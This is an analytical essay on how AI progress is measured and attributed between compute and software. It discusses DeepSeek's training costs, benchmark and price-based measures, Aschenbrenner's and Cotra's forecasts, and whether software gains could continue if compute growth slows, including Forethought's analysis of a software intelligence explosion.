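R1-Zero is the stronger evidence. It scored 77.9 percent on the AIME contest without any example solutions to imitate, compared with 79.8 percent for the finished R1 and 79.2 percent for o1. About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 answers later used for fine-tuning were reasoning examples, generated by an intermediate version of R1 and filtered mainly for correctness. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, copying o1 was not necessary for this level of mathematical reasoning. The account does not rule out that other data, such as the first few thousand examples that taught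 R1 to write its reasoning readably, drew on outside models.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because DeepSeek has published R1's parameters but not its training data, although peer reviewers secured clearer descriptions of that data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a published critique of the *Nature* article, objects that the disclosure of training data is opaque and the work is hard to reproduce.

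Whether DeepSeek's data included answers from OpenAI affects what other developers can conclude from the cost figures, though the hours DeepSeek counted would be the same either way. If those answers mattered, a developer without access to a stronger model could not reproduce V3 for $5.6 million, and some of the apparent gain in efficiency would be due to OpenAI's compute. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

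### Evidence since then

Mertens and colleagues compared DeepSeek with many developers rather than a single rival. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as small developers, the lowest figure among the ten major developers in the study and not statistically different from the small developers' average. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek ranked sixth of ten, with an estimated efficiency about seven times that of Meta and about one-seventh that of xAI.

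The ranking makes DeepSeek look unremarkable because the underlying data overstate V3's compute 18-fold and so understate DeepSeek's efficiency. Correcting this would move DeepSeek up, although other developers' mixture-of-experts models may need the same correction. DeepSeek's large advantage over Meta is consistent with the comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1, but how it ranks against the leading American developers remains unknown because outsiders have to estimate their compute.

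Amodei predicted that American companies would soon reach similar costs by following the same trend, not by copying DeepSeek. One published figure supports his prediction about cost. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released eight months after V3, at 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, a quarter less than V3. That count would not include the training of any larger OpenAI model that supplied data for gpt-oss-120b.

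DeepSeek's next large model also fits his broader claim that companies use efficiency gains for bigger runs. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026 took about three times as many operations as pretraining V3. If its chips had worked as fast as V3's, the run would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That estimate covers only the final pretraining run, as does most of the figure that caused the dispute.

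## How the choice of capability measure changes the shares

The shares of progress credited to compute and to better methods depend on how researchers measure capability. Similarly, whether DeepSeek-V3 looked unusually cheap depended on which model people compared it with.

Suppose a new post-training method adds 5 points to a model's score on each of two benchmarks, A and B. On benchmark A, ten times as much training compute would also have added 5 points, so the method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. On benchmark B, ten times the compute would have added 20 points, so the method's gain is only a quarter of an order of magnitude, or about 1.8. If the developer also trained the new model with ten times the compute, compute's share of the progress is 50 percent on A and 80 percent on B.

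The same gain in score can equal different increases in compute on different benchmarks. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores rose by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5 for every tenfold increase in training compute. At those slopes, a method that adds 6 points on both benchmarks has the same effect as using 3.2 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 2.3 times on MATH Level 5. The slopes are rough, partly because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The GPQA Diamond slope applies only above 10²⁴ FLOP, since most models trained with less did no better than guessing.

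The compute-equivalent gain from post-training varies by benchmark because compute and post-training improve different skills. Reasoning training, for example, raised scores much more on Mock AIME than on GeoBench. If capability were a single number, both inputs would move a model along the same scale, and the gain would be the same on every benchmark.

### What each measure leaves out

Pretraining loss leaves out gains from post-training. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis reports, the two models have the same pretraining loss, and a researcher using loss would find no progress between them. This is one reason loss-based estimates are around 3-fold a year, while MIRI found 16- to 60-fold using an index that includes post-training.

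Benchmark accuracy reflects gains from post-training, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose more compute raises a score from 60 to 80 percent, and better post-training then raises it to 95. Compute accounts for 20 of the 35 points gained, or 57 percent. But compute only halved the errors, while post-training removed three-quarters of the rest. In log-odds, compute added 0.98 and post-training 1.56, so compute's share is 39 percent.

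*The Price of Progress* uses log-odds because earlier studies found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as training compute grows. Log-odds turn that curve into a straight line, so a tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount at any level. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated their Shapley values in both log-odds and percentage points, and no share changed by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The shares may have changed so little because Shapley values average over the orders in which gains are added. If the two gains in the example add up in log-odds, post-training alone would have raised the score to 88 percent, and compute, added last, would have contributed only 7 points. Compute's Shapley value is then 39 percent of the total in points, as it is in log-odds.

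Log-odds can mislead near the top of a benchmark that contains mistakes. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent. A rise from 90 to 94 percent is then a gain of 0.55 in log-odds on the raw scores, but 1.65 if 95 percent counts as a perfect score.

Developers can also train for a benchmark. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that software progress would look faster than it is if models were improving mainly on what researchers can easily measure. He thinks this justifies only slightly more skepticism, because the gains carry over to other tasks to some extent.

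Combining benchmarks into one index reduces the influence of any single test. Epoch AI rescales the scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But the weights are partly arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, much as splitting an input changes Shapley values. A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

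METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Researchers use its logarithm because, when the horizon is measured in minutes, nearly all of a long rise comes at the end and would be attributed to the input that changed last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scale accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. On the fitted line, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. But the tasks are mostly programming, and the line does not show how much of the increase came from compute.

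### The score chosen as the target

The shares also depend on the score at which researchers compare old and new methods. In Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet estimates, better algorithms save far more compute at a hard target than at an easy one. The compute needed to reach 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88 percent halved every 0.67 months. If physical compute doubled every six months, it would account for 56 percent of the growth in effective compute at 60 percent accuracy but 10 percent at 88 percent accuracy.

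Erdil and Besiroglu use this effect to explain why Hernandez and Brown found a halving every 16 months instead of every nine. Hernandez and Brown's target, AlexNet's accuracy, was only about 63 percent, which probably does understate progress, but not by enough to explain most of the gap. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimates, the halving time fell only from about 7.5 months at 70 percent accuracy to 6.7 months at 80 percent. They also suggest another cause. Hernandez and Brown retrained the old models with modern software, which may have hidden some of the progress in software libraries.

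### Whether progress sped up

The measure also affects whether progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. Flexible curves have no built-in advantage, because the researchers judge each curve only on data they did not use to fit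 it.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test is evidence of a speedup but doesn't establish its precise rate. The test also can't separate the causes, because reinforcement learning, longer answers and higher inference spending all arrived within a few months of one another.

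On WeirdML, a single straight line with no speedup predicted progress best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speedup.

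These results imply very different shares for reasoning. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the slower rate is what would have happened without reasoning training and longer answers, those two account for 8 of the 14 points, or 57 percent. The same calculation on WeirdML would attribute almost none of the progress to them.

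Neither figure is reliable. Developers moved money and staff to reasoning models, so the other models probably improved more slowly than they would have otherwise. On WeirdML, gains from reasoning could have replaced gains from pretraining that were running out, which would also produce a straight line.

The date of the speedup is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that ECI growth rose by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and that growth in METR's time horizon rose by 40 percent in October 2024. April was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so those models could not have caused a speedup that began then. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also dated the speedup to April 2024, but its method detected a speedup in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none.

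### The price of a fixed score

For people who want to use a capability, its price is a useful measure. *The Price of Progress* calculated what it cost to run each model on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens the model used by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Its main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

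| | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 90 percent interval | 2.4–11.5 | 5.3–25.9 | 0.7–32 |
| Yearly fall, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold | too few models |
| The same, after hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold | too few models |

Open-weight models, whose parameters are public, are the better guide to software progress because any company can offer them, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The team divided the price declines for these models by the fall in hardware costs and got a software gain of about 3-fold a year. The GPQA Diamond figure that agreed with Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining comes from this calculation. The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. The team assumed that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, but the estimate it cites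 is a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers costs by only 23 percent. Using 23 percent raises the software gain to about 3.5-fold a year.

Which models are included matters more. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier models had beaten on both price and score, the hardware-adjusted price of a given GPQA Diamond score did not fall. The 3-fold rate therefore describes the most cost-efficient models, not typical ones.

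The share of the price decline due to software also depends on the benchmark. Prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones. If that difference reflects competition, as the team assumes, software accounts for 70 percent of the decline on GPQA Diamond and 48 percent on Mock AIME, competition for 9 and 37 percent, and hardware for the rest. The rate of decline also varies with the score range. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The team suggests that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the stronger models more.

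These rates are much lower than the 10- to 1,000-fold yearly declines that an earlier Epoch AI study found in token prices. The team says this is because its cost per benchmark includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use, its data start later, and it had several times more models per benchmark.

#### Progress at a constant price

The team also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running each benchmark had stayed the same. Among the cost-efficient models, progress would have been 48 percent slower on GPQA Diamond, 15 percent slower on Mock AIME and 19 percent slower on SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending was therefore associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. For the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, however, controlling for cost made no difference, so that share may not apply to the frontier.

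The low figure for Mock AIME can be consistent with Ord's estimate that 92 percent of Claude 3.7's gain on that test came from longer answers, because cost and length are different measures. When the price of a token falls, a model can think for longer at the same cost, and the regression counts the resulting gain as progress at constant cost. Ord compared the same model's short and long answers, so he attributed that gain to length.

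### What tenfold effective compute buys

Effective compute is hard to picture as a measure of ability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to translate it into differences in ability between people, to estimate how capable AI systems would become after automating AI research. He calls the post unusually speculative.

Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match top professionals, a tenfold increase in effective compute would let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able within its profession. He also puts the gain in ability at a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as a move from 2,000th best to 100th best. The two measures differ because gaining one standard deviation improves rank by a larger factor near the top of a profession. Moving from the median to one standard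 deviation above it improves a person's rank about threefold, while moving from three to four standard deviations above it improves rank about 43-fold. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations because he thinks the rank measure predicts too little progress beyond the best humans.

His main evidence is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he estimates took 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. GPT-4's advantage, measured in standard deviations of human scores, varied widely between exams:

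| Exam | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| SAT reading and math | 0.5 |

The average is 1.2 standard deviations, so each tenfold increase in effective compute was worth about 0.8 to 1.2. But the conversion depends heavily on the exam. A new method that added half a standard deviation on the SAT would be worth the whole step, or at least 10 times the compute, while the same gain on AP Calculus would be worth only 1.8 to 2.5 times.

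Greenblatt also finds gains of about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, on programming contests and AIME. But OpenAI's tenfold increase between o1 and o3 was in reinforcement learning compute, while the GPT models differed mainly in pretraining, so the two tenfold increases may not be equivalent. Comparisons with human brain size and with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go, suggest larger gains of roughly 2 to 6 standard deviations, but he gives them less weight.

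### Matching the measure to the question

Loss is a good measure for comparing pretraining recipes on the same text, because small differences are easy to detect and post-training does not interfere. To compare finished models, researchers need scores on several benchmarks, and the range of compute shares across those benchmarks is more informative than the average. An index such as ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon is better for tracking progress over many years, preferably alongside a test like WeirdML that developers have had less reason to train for.

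Answering a question about one particular ability requires a threshold set at that ability. For example, a government worried about how soon a small group could train a dangerous model should look at the compute needed to reach the dangerous capability, because an average over easier and harder targets could be wrong by a large factor.

Users can see from the price of reaching a fixed score how quickly an existing capability is getting cheaper, but not what the best performance costs. While the price of reaching a fixed score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold.

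## Forecasts that add orders of magnitude or count pretraining compute alone

Forecasters use the rates behind these shares to predict how capable future models will be. Some estimate how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) each input contributes per year and add them up. Others track only the input that is easiest to count, usually pretraining compute. Both groups made well-known predictions before 2025, and enough time has passed to check many of the numbers they used.

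### Aschenbrenner's sum

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that adds orders of magnitude in June 2024, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of *Situational Awareness*. He argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He compared GPT-2's abilities roughly to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He estimated how much effective compute had grown between the two, projected about the same growth for the years after GPT-4, and expected another jump in ability of the same size.

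His count has three terms. Physical compute in the largest training runs had grown by about 0.5 OOMs, or threefold, a year. Algorithmic efficiency had also grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, a rate he took from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers and Ho and colleagues' study of language models. The third term is unhobbling, his word for changes that let a base model use abilities it already has, such as teaching it to reason step by step or giving it a web browser. He gave no yearly rate for unhobbling.

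Aschenbrenner used estimates that compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). His rate of algorithmic progress would give 2 OOMs over four years, but he credited algorithms with only 1 to 2 because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022. The total was 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and compute supplied 64 to 80 percent of it.

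He thought 2 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a chip cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He considered 3 plausible, with a cluster costing more than $100 billion. He expected better algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. The total is 3 to 6 OOMs, and his best guess was about 5, a 100,000-fold increase.

His best guess of 5 OOMs is higher than his rates imply. Four years at 0.5 OOMs a year each for compute and algorithms gives 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold. Reaching 5 requires either assuming the more expensive cluster or counting the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027.

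| Term | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Estimate for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 to 3 OOMs | about 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | about 0.7 to 1.7 |
| Both | 3 to 6, best guess 5 | about 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Unhobbling | "step-changes", no number | no agreed unit |

The compute figure comes from Grok 4, still the largest known run in July 2026, which took about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 was ahead of Aschenbrenner's rate when xAI released it in July 2025. By October 2026, matching that rate required slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which only GPT-6 Astra could have reached, and only if its run was unusually large. Meeting his lower forecast for 2027 would take four times Grok 4's compute, which is possible. The higher forecast would take 40 times as much, which looks unachievable.

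Spending did grow to roughly the scale he expected, since OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. But developers put only a small part of such budgets into any single training run, so a roughly correct forecast of spending did not give a correct forecast of training compute.

The efficiency figure is an extrapolation. Algorithms had added 1.7 OOMs by October 2026 if the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found up to 2023 continued, or 0.7 if the gain was the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured for recipes and web text in small models. Compute and algorithmic efficiency therefore total less than the 3.6 OOMs that his rates imply for this date, though they could still reach the bottom of his range.

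The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has grown faster since 2024, which indicates that capabilities have not fallen behind in the same way. The likely reason is the term he did not quantify.

### Unhobbling and the missing unit

Aschenbrenner gave several examples of how much unhobbling had already achieved. Human raters liked the answers of a small model trained on human feedback about as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved its results on mathematics problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4's success rate on a set of METR's tasks for AI agents rose from 5 percent for the base model to 20 percent for the released version, and to nearly 40 percent with better post-training, tools and supporting software.

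These gains cannot be added together. Combining the factors of 100 and 10 would give 3 OOMs, but the first describes people's preferences and the second describes mathematics scores. METR's figures are success rates with no compute equivalent. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unhobbling was hard to put on the same scale as compute and algorithms. He still judged it to be at least roughly as large as either, a comparison that requires a common scale, and suggested that algorithmic progress in the broad sense might account for most of the total.

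His most specific prediction about unhobbling was a good one. Models at the time could benefit from only hundreds of tokens of thinking about a problem, and he expected that a small amount of reinforcement learning might let them use millions, or 4 OOMs more. A 2021 study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute, so he estimated that 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of pretraining.

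OpenAI released a preview of o1 three months later. Ruiloba Portilla's data on language models give nearly the same exchange rate as Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of tokens for one OOM of training compute. Early reasoning models used about 30 times as many tokens as their predecessors, which at that rate is worth about 18 times the training compute. Ho and Berg estimated a factor of 9 for o1. Aschenbrenner's prediction was therefore about the right size, but he counted the longer thinking as a gain in capability and did not subtract the extra compute it used.

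### Terms that overlap

Adding orders of magnitude (OOMs) works only if the terms don't overlap or depend on one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a scale for a rough test, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At a fixed recipe, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39, so the whole improvement is equivalent to about 2.7 OOMs of compute.

The terms add up to more than that. GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which is 1 OOM. Efficiency gains at Aschenbrenner's rate add 1.2 OOMs over the 29 months between the two models, and Ho and Berg estimate that the step to reasoning models adds about 1 more. The sum is 3.2 OOMs. Overlap between the terms would produce an excess like this one of 0.5, but the excess is weak evidence of overlap because the slope comes from only 12 Llama models.

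The efficiency rate is also a problem because Ho and colleagues measured progress by the loss, but Aschenbrenner used their rate to predict whether a model could do a researcher's job.

One advantage of measuring efficiency on loss is that the result includes almost no gains from post-training, so a forecaster can add a separate term for unhobbling. This no longer works if the forecaster switches to a newer estimate from benchmarks. Anson Ho's figure of 10-fold a year for Epoch AI includes better data and post-training, so adding unhobbling to it would count post-training twice.

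The choice between the two rates makes a large difference. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts recent growth in effective training compute at about 10-fold a year, the same total as Aschenbrenner's 0.5 and 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Fivefold growth in physical compute and a tenfold gain from software would instead give 50-fold growth a year, or 1.7 OOMs. A forecaster using the second total would expect to reach any given level of effective compute in about 60 percent as much time.

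The statistical uncertainty is larger still. The interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate is 1.5- to 64-fold a year, or 0.7 to 7 OOMs over four years. Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3 OOMs reflects his judgment more than the data.

Aschenbrenner was more cautious about data. Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the largest public web crawl held only about 30 trillion after deduplication, so he warned that pretraining could soon run out of web text and that progress might stall. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds that limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also argues that the scarcity of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it. Aschenbrenner had expected something similar, though he could not know how much reinforcement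 learning would contribute.

### Forecasts that counted too little

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the usual example of a forecast that gave software too little weight. She estimated how much compute was needed to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), she also converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

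Ho reports for Epoch AI that this date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress, a criticism he takes from the writer Scott Alexander. Her estimate was low partly because she had reduced it to allow for the possibility that researchers were improving their methods mainly on the benchmarks they measured.

A small error in the yearly growth rate can shift a forecast by many years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2020 thinks AI needs 12 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and that physical compute will add 0.25 OOMs a year over the long run. If software halves the compute needed every two years, it adds 0.15 OOMs a year, and the forecast date is 2050. If software adds 0.5 OOMs a year, the date is 2036. The date depends more on software when physical compute grows more slowly.

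It is too early to call Cotra's 2050 forecast wrong, because nobody has built the system she was forecasting. Researchers can already check her assumption about software progress, though, and nearly every later estimate is faster than she assumed. Tom Davidson's later model used the same method and originally gave 2040. The AI Futures Project says that compute and algorithms have both progressed faster than he expected, and that updating his inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

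Older forecasts relied on the brain's computing speed, with no separate term for software. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Of these dates, only 2010 has passed, and human-level AI had not arrived by then. The AI Futures Project still considers the record of these forecasts surprisingly good.

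#### The claim that scaling had ended

Other observers made the opposite mistake in late 2024, declaring in headlines that scaling was dead because larger pretraining runs were reportedly no longer improving AI companies' models enough. In 2025, the weak reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5's smaller training run seemed to confirm their view.

The claim was partly right about pretraining, since most companies did stop enlarging their largest runs for a time. According to the news site Transformer, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said pretraining wasn't dead but on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the pause also reflects limits on how fast computing capacity can grow. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times more capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing it every three years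 requires about five times more each year, which he thinks might be feasible.

It was a mistake to treat a pause in one input as a pause in progress. Epoch AI estimates that ECI growth sped up months before the headlines appeared. Anyone who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have missed the acceleration.

#### Overrating the largest model

Counting compute alone can also make a model look better than it is. A ranking by compute would have put GPT-4.5 well ahead of the other models available in early 2025, although reasoning training had already given o1 a similar gain with far less compute.

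Such a ranking would also have put Grok 4 far above GPT-5, even though the two performed about equally well. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result."

Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project switched the default measure on its forecasting website from effective compute to ECI in the August version (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The project's forecasters say that effective compute depends on some measure of capability anyway, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught."

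### If compute grows more slowly

Growth in compute will probably slow at some point. Aschenbrenner expected this, and wrote that the rapid gains of the 2020s were a one-time effect. He thought that by the end of the decade companies would be spending as much on a cluster as they could afford, chip makers would have used up the gains from specializing chips for AI, and most of the available talent would be working in the field. He also thought human-level AI could take much longer if the rapid gains did not produce it within five to ten years.

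Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts an earlier slowdown, arguing that investors unsure of their returns will prefer to build in steps, releasing products and checking the income before paying for more. Larger projects also take longer to go from the first decision to a finished model.

If each year compute grows fivefold and software efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold, compute accounts for 59 to 41 percent of progress. Halting compute growth would remove that share only if software would improve just as fast without more compute. The table shows what remains of the former pace under three assumptions about software.

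| Assumption | Compute growth halves | Compute growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Software gains do not depend on compute | 70–79% | 41–59% |
| Half of the software gains depend on larger training runs | 60–65% | 20–29% |
| Software gains depend on compute for experiments | 50% | falls toward zero |

In each pair, the first figure is for 3-fold software gains and the second for 10-fold. The second assumption follows from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, in which efficiency improved only about half as fast when training compute stayed constant. The third comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which describes algorithmic progress by

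dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. As algorithms improve, each further gain becomes harder to find, so A grows steadily only if E grows fast enough to compensate. The steady growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E.

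In this model, halving the growth of all compute eventually halves the growth of algorithms too, so total progress falls by half whatever compute's historical share was. If compute for experiments stopped growing, progress would fade gradually. For example, if β is 1 and algorithms had been improving threefold a year, they would improve about 5-fold over the next four years instead of 81-fold.

The dependence on experiments is an assumption, which the researchers chose because it was plausible and kept the model simple. An appendix adds human labor as a second input. The researchers point out that the assumption rules out an AI-driven surge in software progress at constant compute, because in this model no amount of research labor can make up for a lack of compute.

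#### Evidence that software depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They criticize forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at every level of compute, including GATE and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Most of the gains in their reconstruction grew with the size of the training run. If compute stopped growing, those gains would stop too, and further progress would require new discoveries.

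New discoveries may also become harder to recognize. Small tests can hide or exaggerate a method's benefit. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Ho's review for Epoch AI. A company has to run large experiments to find out which methods will work in its largest models.

The past year offers some evidence on the other side. As far as outsiders know, nobody exceeded Grok 4's training compute between July 2025 and July 2026, but models kept improving. Ho thinks better data explains this more naturally than methods that depend on scale. Ho also thinks developers might keep raising data quality without larger training runs, for example by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning.

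This is a weaker test than it seems, because only the size of the largest training run stopped growing. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, much of which could go to experiments, and developers were also spending more on reinforcement learning and longer answers. The year therefore shows that progress can continue for a while without larger final training runs, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if companies could not buy more chips.

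### Whether software could continue alone

In most simulations with the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, software accounts for most of the progress toward human-level AI. Progress in the model can still slow, because growth in compute and labor may decline as companies run into limits on chip production, investment and energy. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that both inputs grow more slowly in the later years of the model. If human-level AI does not arrive early, it could therefore arrive much later.

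By August 2026 the project had changed how it estimates when AI will be able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Its preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, assumes that the speedup is now 2 times and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. He expects full automation when the speedup reaches 20 times. The part above 1 would then have grown from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in the spring of 2028.

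This method needs no shares, but its starting point is uncertain. METR measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times and considered it an underestimate, while Anthropic employees reported 4 times in a survey. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 would move the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to fall 2027. The extrapolation also assumes that whatever has driven the trend, including growth in compute, will continue, so the project's full model adjusts for changes in the inputs.

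The forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. Their December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, mainly because they revised their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters also estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

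The August version simulates the training run that a developer needs before a new method can improve its best model, whereas earlier versions let better software take effect at once. This change makes very fast progress less likely and lets the forecasters estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute. But each tenfold increase in training compute still adds the same number of ECI points whatever the methods, so the forecasting model does not include the interaction that Gundlach and colleagues measured between transformers and scale.

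#### Forethought on data

The question matters most for a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research by improving their own software, using roughly the same chips. In September 2026, Forethought examined whether a shortage of data would prevent this. Software progress by definition means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, so the loop does not need a growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in many experiments.

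Forethought expects data problems to cause two delays. Developers have improved data mostly by selecting good human work or paying experts to produce more, which will stop helping once AI is better than the experts. AI systems also know today's methods from millions of human explanations and code examples, which will not exist for methods that AI has just invented. Forethought argues that because each delay makes every step of progress harder by about the same amount, the steps could still become faster and faster, even if each took 50 percent longer. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

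The argument is weakest in assuming that the handicap stays constant. According to the same post, once AI surpasses human experts, it has to use scarce compute to think up better examples than any it has seen. If this takes more compute at every step while the number of chips stays fixed, the handicap would grow and the steps might not speed up. Forethought argues that the effect is small because data in some fields has already come close to expert quality, perhaps without a slowdown in software progress.

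Forethought is less confident about scale dependence, which it treats as a shortage of compute, not data. It says that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, this "could very plausibly block" the explosion.

The reason is the parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, the feedback loop fades. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so halving the median would give 0.6.

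A correction in the other direction could be just as large. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that several published estimates of r assume software progress of about 3-fold a year, while his own best guess is 10-fold. He says the faster rate should raise those estimates several times over, but on a logarithmic scale 10-fold is only 2.1 times as fast as 3-fold. If Forethought's median rests on the slower rate, applying both corrections gives 1.2 × 2.1 ÷ 2, or about 1.3. That is close to the original 1.2, and still close enough to 1 that small errors could change the outcome.

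After weighing the two effects, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but he does not think the need for compute rules it out. He still sees about a 15 percent chance of 5 orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Aschenbrenner's best guess is that compute and algorithms together will add that much between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.
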